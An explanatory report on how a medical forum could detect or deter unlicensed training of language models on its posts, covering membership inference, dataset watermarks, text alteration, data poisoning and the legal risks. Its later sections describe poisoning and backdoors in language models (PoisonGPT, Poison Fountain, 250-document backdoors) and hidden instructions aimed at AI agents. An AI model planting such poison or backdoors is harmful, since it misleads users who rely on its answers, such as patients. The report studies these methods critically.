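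A reliable test might also deter model owners from training on the text without permission. Suppose the forum charges $50,000 for a licence, and a start-up expects to pay $1 million if it is caught training without one. If the chance of being caught is 2%, the expected cost of training without a licence is $20,000, which is less than the licence fee. At 10%, the expected cost is $100,000, and the licence is cheaper. The start-up will be deterred only if it believes that the test works and that the forum would sue.

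### Testing text that carries no mark

Membership inference usually starts with the loss, because an unusually low loss on Anna's post suggests that the model trained on it. But a post about a common question can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it, so better tests compare the loss with that of a *reference model* that did not train on the text. If the loss on Anna's post falls from 2.6 under the open model the start-up began with to 2.1 under the start-up's own model, while the loss on similar unpublished posts falls only from 2.6 to 2.5, the start-up probably trained on her post.

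The forum can't calculate a loss from a chatbot's answers alone, because the calculation requires the probability of every token. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a quick test for fine-tuned models, but it requires those probabilities and access to the original model or a similar one. A start-up that offers its chatbot through a web page would normally provide neither.

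To accuse anyone, the forum must also know how often its test flags a model that never trained on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can find this out. An outsider would have to retrain the model without the text, but wouldn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure.

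Researchers have tried to get around this by testing models on texts published after their training data was collected. But newer texts mention newer events, so the two groups differ regardless of the model. Another idea is to compare a published text with the author's private drafts. Zhang and colleagues show the flaw by imagining that J. K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the books would still predict "Harry Potter" more easily, because the web has many reviews and fan pages about him. Similarly, a model could predict a doctor's answer easily because other sites have quoted it.

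Even tests that use a great deal of computing power do poorly at telling whether a single text was used in training. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models. Under realistic pretraining conditions, their test's AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts that the test most strongly identified as training data had not been used in training.

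### The strongest recent test

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, removed the unfair comparison. They repeated a stage of Olmo 2's training, using the version with one billion weights and 50 billion tokens of text. They inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin toss. The Allen Institute's own run used the same data in the same order, except for the text that the inserted documents replaced, so it provided a nearly perfect reference model, which no real data owner would have.

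With this reference model, the test had an AUC of 0.767 on documents that appeared once in the training data. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If somebody screened 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000. Without any reference model, the AUC was at most 0.566.

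The test did better on text like the forum's. Banaei and colleagues caught 52% of the inserted posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, when they set a separate threshold for that source. Repetition also helped, and the test caught 79% of scientific papers that the model saw eight times, though this rests on only about 100 pairs. Several passes of fine-tuning should therefore make the forum's text easier to detect.

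Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger than evidence about one document. With the near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting use at the usual 5% significance level. With only an earlier published version of the model, 87 pairs were needed for the same chance. The forum could prepare for such a test by pairing similar new exchanges and publishing one from each pair at random. It would have to hold back some answers, and would still need the model's token probabilities.

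A model owner can weaken this evidence by rewording the text before training on it. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026), the best of several tests on a fine-tuned model caught between 12% and 20% of training texts, depending on the collection, at a false alarm rate of 1%. After paraphrasing, it caught between 3% and 8%, and the model answered questions about the material roughly as well as before. A model owner can also dispute a positive result by forging a training log that omits the disputed text, as *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes.

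### Why a random mark is better evidence

An owner who adds a random mark before publication no longer needs to know how a model that wasn't trained on the text would behave. Suppose the forum finds 20 places in its doctors' answers where two wordings are equally good, such as "with food" and "with a meal". It tosses a coin to choose which wording to publish at each place. Later, it checks which wording the start-up's chatbot is more likely to produce at each place.

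A chatbot that never trained on the archive may have strong preferences of its own, but the coin tosses had nothing to do with them. It should therefore match the forum's choice about half the time. If it matches 16 of 20, the probability of a result at least that good by chance is

[C(20,16) + C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%

where C(20,16) is the number of ways to choose 16 places out of 20. This probability is called the *p-value*. It is not the probability that the start-up is innocent. If the forum tested 100 chatbots, none of which had used its archive, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one matched 16 or more. The forum should therefore choose its suspect for other reasons, such as a sudden download of the archive, and fix the test before looking at the answers.

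Zhang and colleagues propose a version that hides a random string in each page's code. If the owner picks the string at random from 1,000 candidates and the model's loss on it is among the ten lowest, the false alarm rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. Nobody would quote a meaningless string, so this avoids the Harry Potter problem.

### Marking a dataset with pairs of words

Hidden strings are easy to delete. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, instead make certain ordinary words occur together more often than they normally would. A *dataset watermark* of this kind works as follows:

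1. The owner ranks words by how many texts contain them and keeps those from about 50th to 500th place. These 450 or so words can form about 100,000 pairs.
2. The owner draws 250 pairs at random and keeps the list secret. This list is the *key*.
3. A program finds texts that contain only one word of a secret pair. A language model decides whether the missing word would fit, or whether the other word could go, without changing the meaning. Another model makes the edits, and the whole process runs three times.
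4. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 20,000 times to write a question and records which words appear together in each output.
5. For every possible pair, the owner calculates how much more strongly the two words go together in the outputs than in the original dataset. A pair counts as a hit if their correlation has risen by at least 0.03.
6. The owner checks whether the secret pairs contain more hits than a random draw of 250 pairs would.

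One edit added the words "found by scientists" to an exam question about what keeps the Moon in orbit. Each edit is small, but the effect adds up over 1,000 questions.

The p-value comes from the same reasoning as the coin tosses:

p = Pr(a random draw of 250 pairs contains at least as many hits as the key)

If 5,000 of the 100,000 pairs are hits, a random draw contains 12.5 hits on average. If the key contains 25, the p-value is below 0.1%. Huang and colleagues prove that when a model's outputs do not depend on the key, the chance of a p-value of 1% or less is at most 1%, and likewise for any other level. The proof holds for any model and any training method because the randomness comes from the owner's draw. But the owner must be able to show that the draw came first, perhaps by leaving a sealed copy of the key with a notary.

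Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on three sets of 1,000 marked exam questions and detected the mark (p < 0.05) in 58 of 60 runs. They then mixed one of the marked sets with unmarked summaries of scientific papers. The table gives the median p-value over five keys.

| Model (billions of weights) | Marked text only | 3.3% of tokens marked | 1.6% marked | 0.7% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
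| Gemma-2 (2) | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.265 | 0.178 |
| Llama-3 (8) | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2 (9) | below 0.000001 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

All four models showed the mark when it covered 3.3% of the fine-tuning tokens, and the two larger models still showed it at 0.7%. The forum's archive would probably make up a much larger share of a medical start-up's data. Huang and colleagues did not test the method in pretraining, where that share would be tiny.

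The mark survived random deletions, synonym substitutions and inserted emojis in nearly all the tests. Huang and colleagues do not claim that it survives a complete rewrite. Like any alteration, the mark covers only new posts.

Another problem for the forum is that Huang and colleagues put the mark in the questions. Developers who fine-tune chatbots often calculate the loss only on the answers. If they do, the model would learn little about which words go together in the questions, and the forum would have to edit its doctors' answers instead. In the experiments, a language model judged that the edits preserved the correct answer in about 96% of cases, which is not good enough for advice about dosages.

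### A mark for one person's posts

Anna has too few posts for the word-pair method. *SLIM* (Wu and Cao, 2026) presents a mark designed for someone in her position. The owner takes one unusual text and splits it after roughly the first fifth. A language model rewords the opening 16 times and writes a different continuation for each version, and the owner publishes all 16. A model trained on them learns many different continuations for nearly the same opening, so its own continuations become unusually varied at that point.

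To test for this, Anna would ask the suspect model 60 times to continue the original opening, and 60 times to continue the same opening without its last three words. She would compare how similar the first three words of the continuations are within each group. Wu and Cao summarise the difference as a t-statistic, a standard measure of the gap between two averages, and compare it with the t-statistic for the model before fine-tuning.

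SLIM distinguished marked texts from unmarked ones in a fine-tuned model with four billion weights, using 16 versions hidden among 500,000 scientific abstracts. Tests without the original model for comparison used 64 versions. The signal faded as the training set grew, and it did not appear in a model with one billion weights. The results come from only a few marked texts, and the threshold was set by experiment, so SLIM lacks the guarantee of the word-pair method.

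This would have a serious drawback for Anna, because she would have to post 16 versions of her father's medical history, most of them with invented endings, on a forum where other patients look for reliable information. Wu and Cao acknowledge that someone who reads a few of the marked texts may notice something odd.

### How the marks compare

Several other methods have a language model reword every text. A random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the rewording model chooses the green ones slightly more often. A model trained on the reworded texts picks up some of this bias. STAMP, for example, publishes one rewording of each text, keeps others private and checks whether the suspect model predicts the published one more accurately. TRACE hides a related pattern and looks for it in the suspect model's output.

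| Mark | What the owner adds | What the test needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Meaningless characters | Token probabilities | Simple filters find them |
| Invented facts | Repeated false statements | Answers to questions | Misleads readers, and the repetition is easy to detect |
| Rewording, STAMP | A new version of every text | Token probabilities | More false alarms than the stated rate |
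| Rewording, TRACE | A new version of every text | Output only | Detected in 36 of 60 runs |
| Word pairs | A few words per text | Thousands of outputs | Untested in pretraining and against full rewriting |
| SLIM | Many versions of one text | 120 outputs, plus a comparison | Needs false continuations |

Huang and colleagues checked STAMP on models that had never trained on marked data. In one test, it raised a false alarm in 15.8% of trials when the stated rate was 5%. A stated p-value is therefore reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold.

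### What a positive result would show in a dispute

Suppose the forum marks new answers, tests the start-up's chatbot and gets a p-value of 0.1%. That is strong evidence that the marked text influenced the model, but it doesn't show where the start-up got its copy. The start-up could have scraped the forum or downloaded a dataset someone else had released. The open model it fine-tuned may also have been trained on the forum's pages, which the forum can check by running the same test on that model. The hospital that gives records to several auditors could mark each auditor's copy with a different key, so that a positive test would point to the copy that leaked.

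A low p-value also does not show that the use was unlawful. The start-up might have a licence, or a court might find the training to be fair use. The result gives little information about how much the archive improved the chatbot, which matters for damages. A negative result would not prove that the start-up didn't use the archive, since it could have reworded the text before training.

### Have courts weighed such evidence?

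No published ruling so far appears to have depended on membership inference or a dataset watermark. According to Ertan and colleagues, the fair-use ruling on Anthropic's use of books relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that authors suing Nvidia got past the first stage in May 2026 because they had plausibly alleged that it trained a model on a dataset containing their books.

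A lawsuit by authors against the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML has come closer to a dispute over technical proof. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California first dismissed the authors' claim about one model, DBRX. After the companies handed over internal documents, the authors could link their books to the model's development and quote employees, and Breyer allowed the claim in April 2026 (*Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, 2026). No statistical test appears in the order.

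The defendants later asked the court to exclude an expert who had used ChatGPT to judge whether a model had memorised the authors' works (Mealey's, *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert*, 2026). The authors reply that the method easily meets the standard for expert evidence (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026, which seems to concern the same dispute). The court scheduled a hearing for 30 October 2026 on whether to decide the case without a trial, according to the title page of a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026).

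When American judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable, they can consider its known error rate. The word-pair test has a known error rate and ordinary membership inference does not, so evidence from a random mark should be more likely to reach a jury. The forum may need this evidence only at the start of a case, because a low p-value and server logs of a mass download could together be enough for a court to order the start-up to disclose its training files.

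## Who else is affected when published text is altered?

The patients who visit the forum receive the same pages as the start-up that scrapes it. Any shortcut, warning or hidden mark the forum adds to its text therefore also reaches its readers, search engines, researchers and archives.

### What patients would read

Java and colleagues compared RegText's output with the original text. Word overlap was 0.96 to 0.98, where 1 means identical, and similarity in meaning was 0.89 to 0.92. A grammar checker found new errors in 3 to 4% of sentences. They conclude that RegText preserves the text's meaning and structure.

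Readers would probably be less satisfied with altered text than its word-overlap score suggests. RegText inserted "piston" twice into a racing story of 25 words. The usual formula for word overlap gives the altered story a score of 2 × 25 / (25 + 27) = 0.96, because all the original words remain in the same order. Any two inserted words would give the same score, so putting "not" in front of "safe" in a doctor's answer would lower the score no more than adding "piston".

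Zhao and colleagues scored several methods on similarity in meaning and on perplexity, which is usually lower for smoother text.

| Version of the text | Similarity in meaning | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 17.8 |
| Five random tokens at the end | 0.97 | 28.0 |
| Word search by Li, Liu and Gao | 0.97 | 21.9 |
| RegText | 0.94 | 20.2 |
| TextCloak | 0.95 | 11.4 |

Text ending in gibberish scored higher for preserving meaning than TextCloak's readable rewrites. Perplexity exposes the gibberish but doesn't measure accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues trained a rewriter without rewarding it for preserving meaning, it produced fluent text about something else, with perplexity falling to 7.1 and similarity to 0.48.

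They also asked three people and three AI models to rate 20 examples from each of the six tasks on a scale from 1 to 3. TextCloak scored 2.91 for usefulness to a human reader, against 2.99 for the clean text, and the two were level for fluency. The paper combines the ratings of people and AI models, so we can't tell whether the people were less satisfied. The 0.08 gap in usefulness could mean that 8% of ratings fell from 3 to 2, or that 4% fell from 3 to 1, the rating for a question that nobody can answer reliably because essential information is missing or wrong.

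That difference matters on a medical site. Suppose a patient writes that her father takes 2.5 mg of ramipril, and the rewriter changes this to 25 mg. In the reply, which TextCloak leaves alone, the doctor still calls it a low dose. A later reader would see a doctor approve ten times the actual dose. Changing one number barely affects a similarity score, and TextCloak tells its rewriter to preserve facts but doesn't check them one by one.

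The ratings could easily miss such errors too. If one question in 200 contained such an error, a sample of 120 would have a 55% chance of including none, while the forum would publish about 50 in its 10,000 questions. A program could reject any rewrite that changes a number, unit or drug name. Someone would still have to read the rest, and at one minute each, 10,000 questions would take 167 hours.

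Disclaimer Injection puts a false warning in front of the patient's words without changing them. Zhang and Sun say the text remains readable, but they report no test with readers. Their example warns that "this product may cause serious injury" before a question about rubbing an old lamp. On the forum, such a sentence might frighten a patient into stopping a medicine. Regular visitors would learn to skip the warnings, including the real ones.

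### Hidden characters and the software that reads them

ExpShield keeps every original character, so sighted readers see the question as Anna wrote it. But many people read pages with software that, like a scraper, works from the page's code.

Blind patients use screen readers, which read a page aloud. Web designers often place text outside the visible screen so that only screen readers pick it up. Liu and colleagues hide added tokens with the same kind of styling. With a budget of 1, a blind patient might hear as many meaningless tokens as real ones. The forum could label the added tokens so that screen readers skip them, but a scraper could use the same label to delete the tokens.

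Invisible characters cause different problems. *Innamark* (2025), which presents a method for hiding messages in the spaces between words, cautions that screen readers and automatic translation may have trouble with such text, and calls for research on the question. *Invisible Threats* (2023), a study of attacks on text-recognition software, cites a demonstration that zero-width characters made Google Translate produce wrong results. Translation software may handle them better today, but the forum would have to test this before patients relied on it.

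ExpShield's strongest variant splits the words that are hardest to predict, which on a medical forum are often the names of drugs and illnesses. A program that compares characters exactly treats "ramipril" with a zero-width space inside as a different word. A patient might not find the name with the forum's search box, or might paste it into a pharmacy's website and get no results. A browser could also split the name across two lines without a hyphen.

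*Out of Sight* (2026) proposes invisible characters as a protection against AI agents that collect web content, but acknowledges that such methods could obstruct accessibility services, audits and scholarly crawlers. It urges platforms and standards bodies to develop ways of disclosing their use.

The forum's hidden text could also be mistaken for an attack. People hide instructions to AI agents in web text, and security tools search for the same zero-width characters and zero-size fonts that ExpShield uses. A cautious browser or AI assistant might therefore flag the forum's pages or remove the hidden material, even though hidden text isn't necessarily malicious. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found hidden text in 3.4% of 142.7 million posts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and almost all of it was in ordinary code comments.

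### Researchers, archives and paying customers

Some people have a good claim to the clean text. A university may want to study which side effects patients ask about, an archive may want to preserve the forum, and a developer may have paid for a licence. Zhao and colleagues warn that TextCloak could damage legitimate models if somebody applied it to collections that others are entitled to use. They say owners should protect only data whose use they have the right to restrict.

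The EU's research exception covers the forum's public pages, so they don't fit this rule neatly. The exception lets owners take only the measures needed to keep their servers secure, and altering the wording of a page doesn't make a server more secure.

The forum could keep a clean copy and put a notice on each page explaining that the wording has changed and how to request the original. Researchers would sign an agreement to get it, and licensed buyers would download it through an account. The forum would then have to maintain two archives. If a doctor corrected a dosage in one but not the other, patients and researchers would read different advice.

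*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether poisoned datasets could mislead AI systems that do research. It kept the datasets off the public internet and offered password-protected copies on request. The forum would instead publish the altered text and put a password on the clean version, so anyone who didn't know to ask would get the worse one.

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If 20 organisations held the clean copy and each had a 2% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak would be 33% within a year and 87% within five years. A leaked copy would be more useful to the start-up than an old crawl because it would include newer posts. A different watermark in each copy could help the forum trace a leak but wouldn't undo it. It would be safer to let researchers run their programs on the forum's own server and take away only the results, though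 a licensed developer who wants to train a model would probably need the text itself.

### When protection becomes poisoning

*Data poisoning* means adding material to training data to make a model worse or change its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues say TextCloak differs in purpose, because it protects an owner whereas poisoners act maliciously. They also say that affected models merely do worse on the protected task. For the forum, though, that task is answering patients' questions, and some models in their tests did worse than before fine-tuning. Bad advice from such a model can harm patients, whatever the forum intended.

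Zhang and Sun concede that others could reuse Disclaimer Injection for poisoning or sabotage. For instance, somebody could add its warnings to a dataset they don't own. The method doesn't require access to the model it damages.

People already release deliberately false text, and some of it reaches shared archives. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 931,640 Reddit posts and found 3,312 actions against AI, of which only 4.6% involved poisoning. It also studied Poison Fountain, a service that gives crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Two thirds of the service's code samples had serious defects, such as invented facts or broken logic. A public set of filters for training data, which check form and not correctness, accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code.

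Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl, and one in FineWeb, that came from Poison Fountain or from tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. That is a tiny number among billions of pages, but universities and small open projects use these collections too. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026) says that 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of any size. Zhang and colleagues cite a narrower result, that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. It doesn't follow that 250 altered forum posts would make a model worse at medicine.

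### The ethics of self-help

Nightshade poisons pictures by altering them so that image generators trained on them learn false associations. Ben Zhao, the University of Chicago computer scientist who led its development, told Scientific American that companies may prefer to pay for licences if unlicensed pictures become expensive to clean. According to Communications of the ACM, he has also described artists who felt they had lost their identity as well as their income when anyone could generate pictures in their style.

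Thomson, an Australian researcher in visual communication, sees poisoning as a response to a violation of artists' and users' moral rights. Yacura (2024), in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, notes that opt-outs usually cover only future datasets, and suggests that protective tools may give artists some peace of mind until regulation gets stricter. Bailey, in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, expects blocking to fail and takes the Luddites as a model. He describes their machine-breaking as calculated protest against systems that devalued skilled work.

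In their article in Stuff, the sociologist Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University compare poisoning to civil disobedience and sabotage in labour disputes. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help to stabilise a just constitution. But they also raise the main objection, that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning may add to the harm it is meant to resist. Mirjalili gives the example of PoisonGPT, a model that researchers deliberately compromised to show it could spread false information while seeming normal. *Data Leverage* (2020), a paper on how the public can put pressure on technology companies, also notes that poisoning generally involves deception and affects a platform's other users.

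The forum has a good case for denying the start-up any benefit from its archive, since the start-up has no claim to it and its customers lose nothing they had before. The forum has a much weaker case for making a medical chatbot worse, because that would harm patients like its own members. The start-up shares the blame if it took the text without permission and released the model without testing it, but that doesn't protect patients who follow the chatbot's advice.

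Rawls's account also fits secret poisoning badly, because he defines civil disobedience as a public act. The forum could meet this condition by announcing that it has altered its text. According to *Data Leverage*, poisoning that a company can detect and delete becomes a data strike, in which people withhold their data. If a developer saw the notice and dropped the archive, the forum would get what it wanted and no chatbot user would be worse off. But the notice would also alert a start-up that was ready to clean the text, so the forum would trade some protection against determined model owners for less risk to everyone else.

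### Could the forum be liable?

No court appears to have decided whether people can be liable for altering their own published text to impair AI training, and the closest legal writing concerns other situations. Bick (2024) calls poisoning a "novel legal self-help technique" but describes changing an AI algorithm rather than a web page. The law firm Penningtons' *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* treats poisoning as a risk for organisations that buy AI systems.

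Computer-crime law is the most obvious danger. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids knowingly transmitting information and thereby intentionally damaging somebody's computer without authorisation. Damage includes impairing the integrity of a program or data. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) think that a customer who sends inputs that trick an AI service into a wrong answer is unlikely to have caused damage under the Act. The forum's position differs because it sends a page only when a crawler requests it, but a start-up could argue that altered weights are an impaired program. The start-up would have to prove intent, which would be easier if the forum had chosen a method designed to make models worse than they were before fine-tuning.

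German law also punishes computer sabotage. Schoettner (2026) lists it among the possibly relevant offences in *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, a set of seminar slides. Slides are weak authority, and these don't explain how the offence would apply to an owner's own website.

The forum has less to fear from a contract claim by the start-up, because it has normally promised the start-up nothing. Stuff's article says that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service, but those terms bind the forum only if it has accepted them, for example by opening an account. A buyer who paid for clean text and received the protected version would have a much simpler claim.

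The forum's members could object too. If they hold the copyright in their posts, the forum needs their permission to publish altered versions. In many countries, authors can also object to distortions that harm their reputation. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a post that states the wrong dose for Anna's father is inaccurate.

The forum's readers would probably have the strongest negligence claims. The forum invites patients to rely on its pages, so a court could readily find that it owed them a duty of care when it changed a question about medicines. Someone harmed by the start-up's chatbot would have to show that the forum's change caused the injury, even though the start-up chose to copy the text, train on it and release the result. The forum could cite each of those decisions in its defence, although a method chosen to make medical models fail would make the harm easier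 to foresee.

### Does altered text count as a lock?

If the law treated the forum's alterations as a technical protection, removing them might be unlawful, which could help the forum in court. American law makes this difficult. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* explains that, under section 1201, a measure controls access if people ordinarily need information, a process or a treatment authorised by the owner to get to the work. Anyone can open the forum's altered page and read it without any of these.

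Section 1201 also covers measures that protect an owner's rights, such as the right to control copying. But altered text doesn't prevent copying; it only makes the copy less useful for training. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) explains that this part of the law prohibits trafficking in tools that get around such measures. A start-up that wrote its own cleaning program and kept it private would probably not break that rule.

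The forum has a better argument in the EU. The 2001 copyright directive protects measures that restrict uses the owner hasn't authorised, and its examples include encryption, scrambling "or other transformation" of a work. TextCloak's rewriting is a transformation, and a valid Article 4 refusal would make commercial training an unauthorised use. The start-up could then be liable for stripping the protection as well as for copying the text. But the directive covers only effective measures, meaning those that achieve their protective purpose. The start-up could argue that the protection was never effective because one round of paraphrasing removed it.
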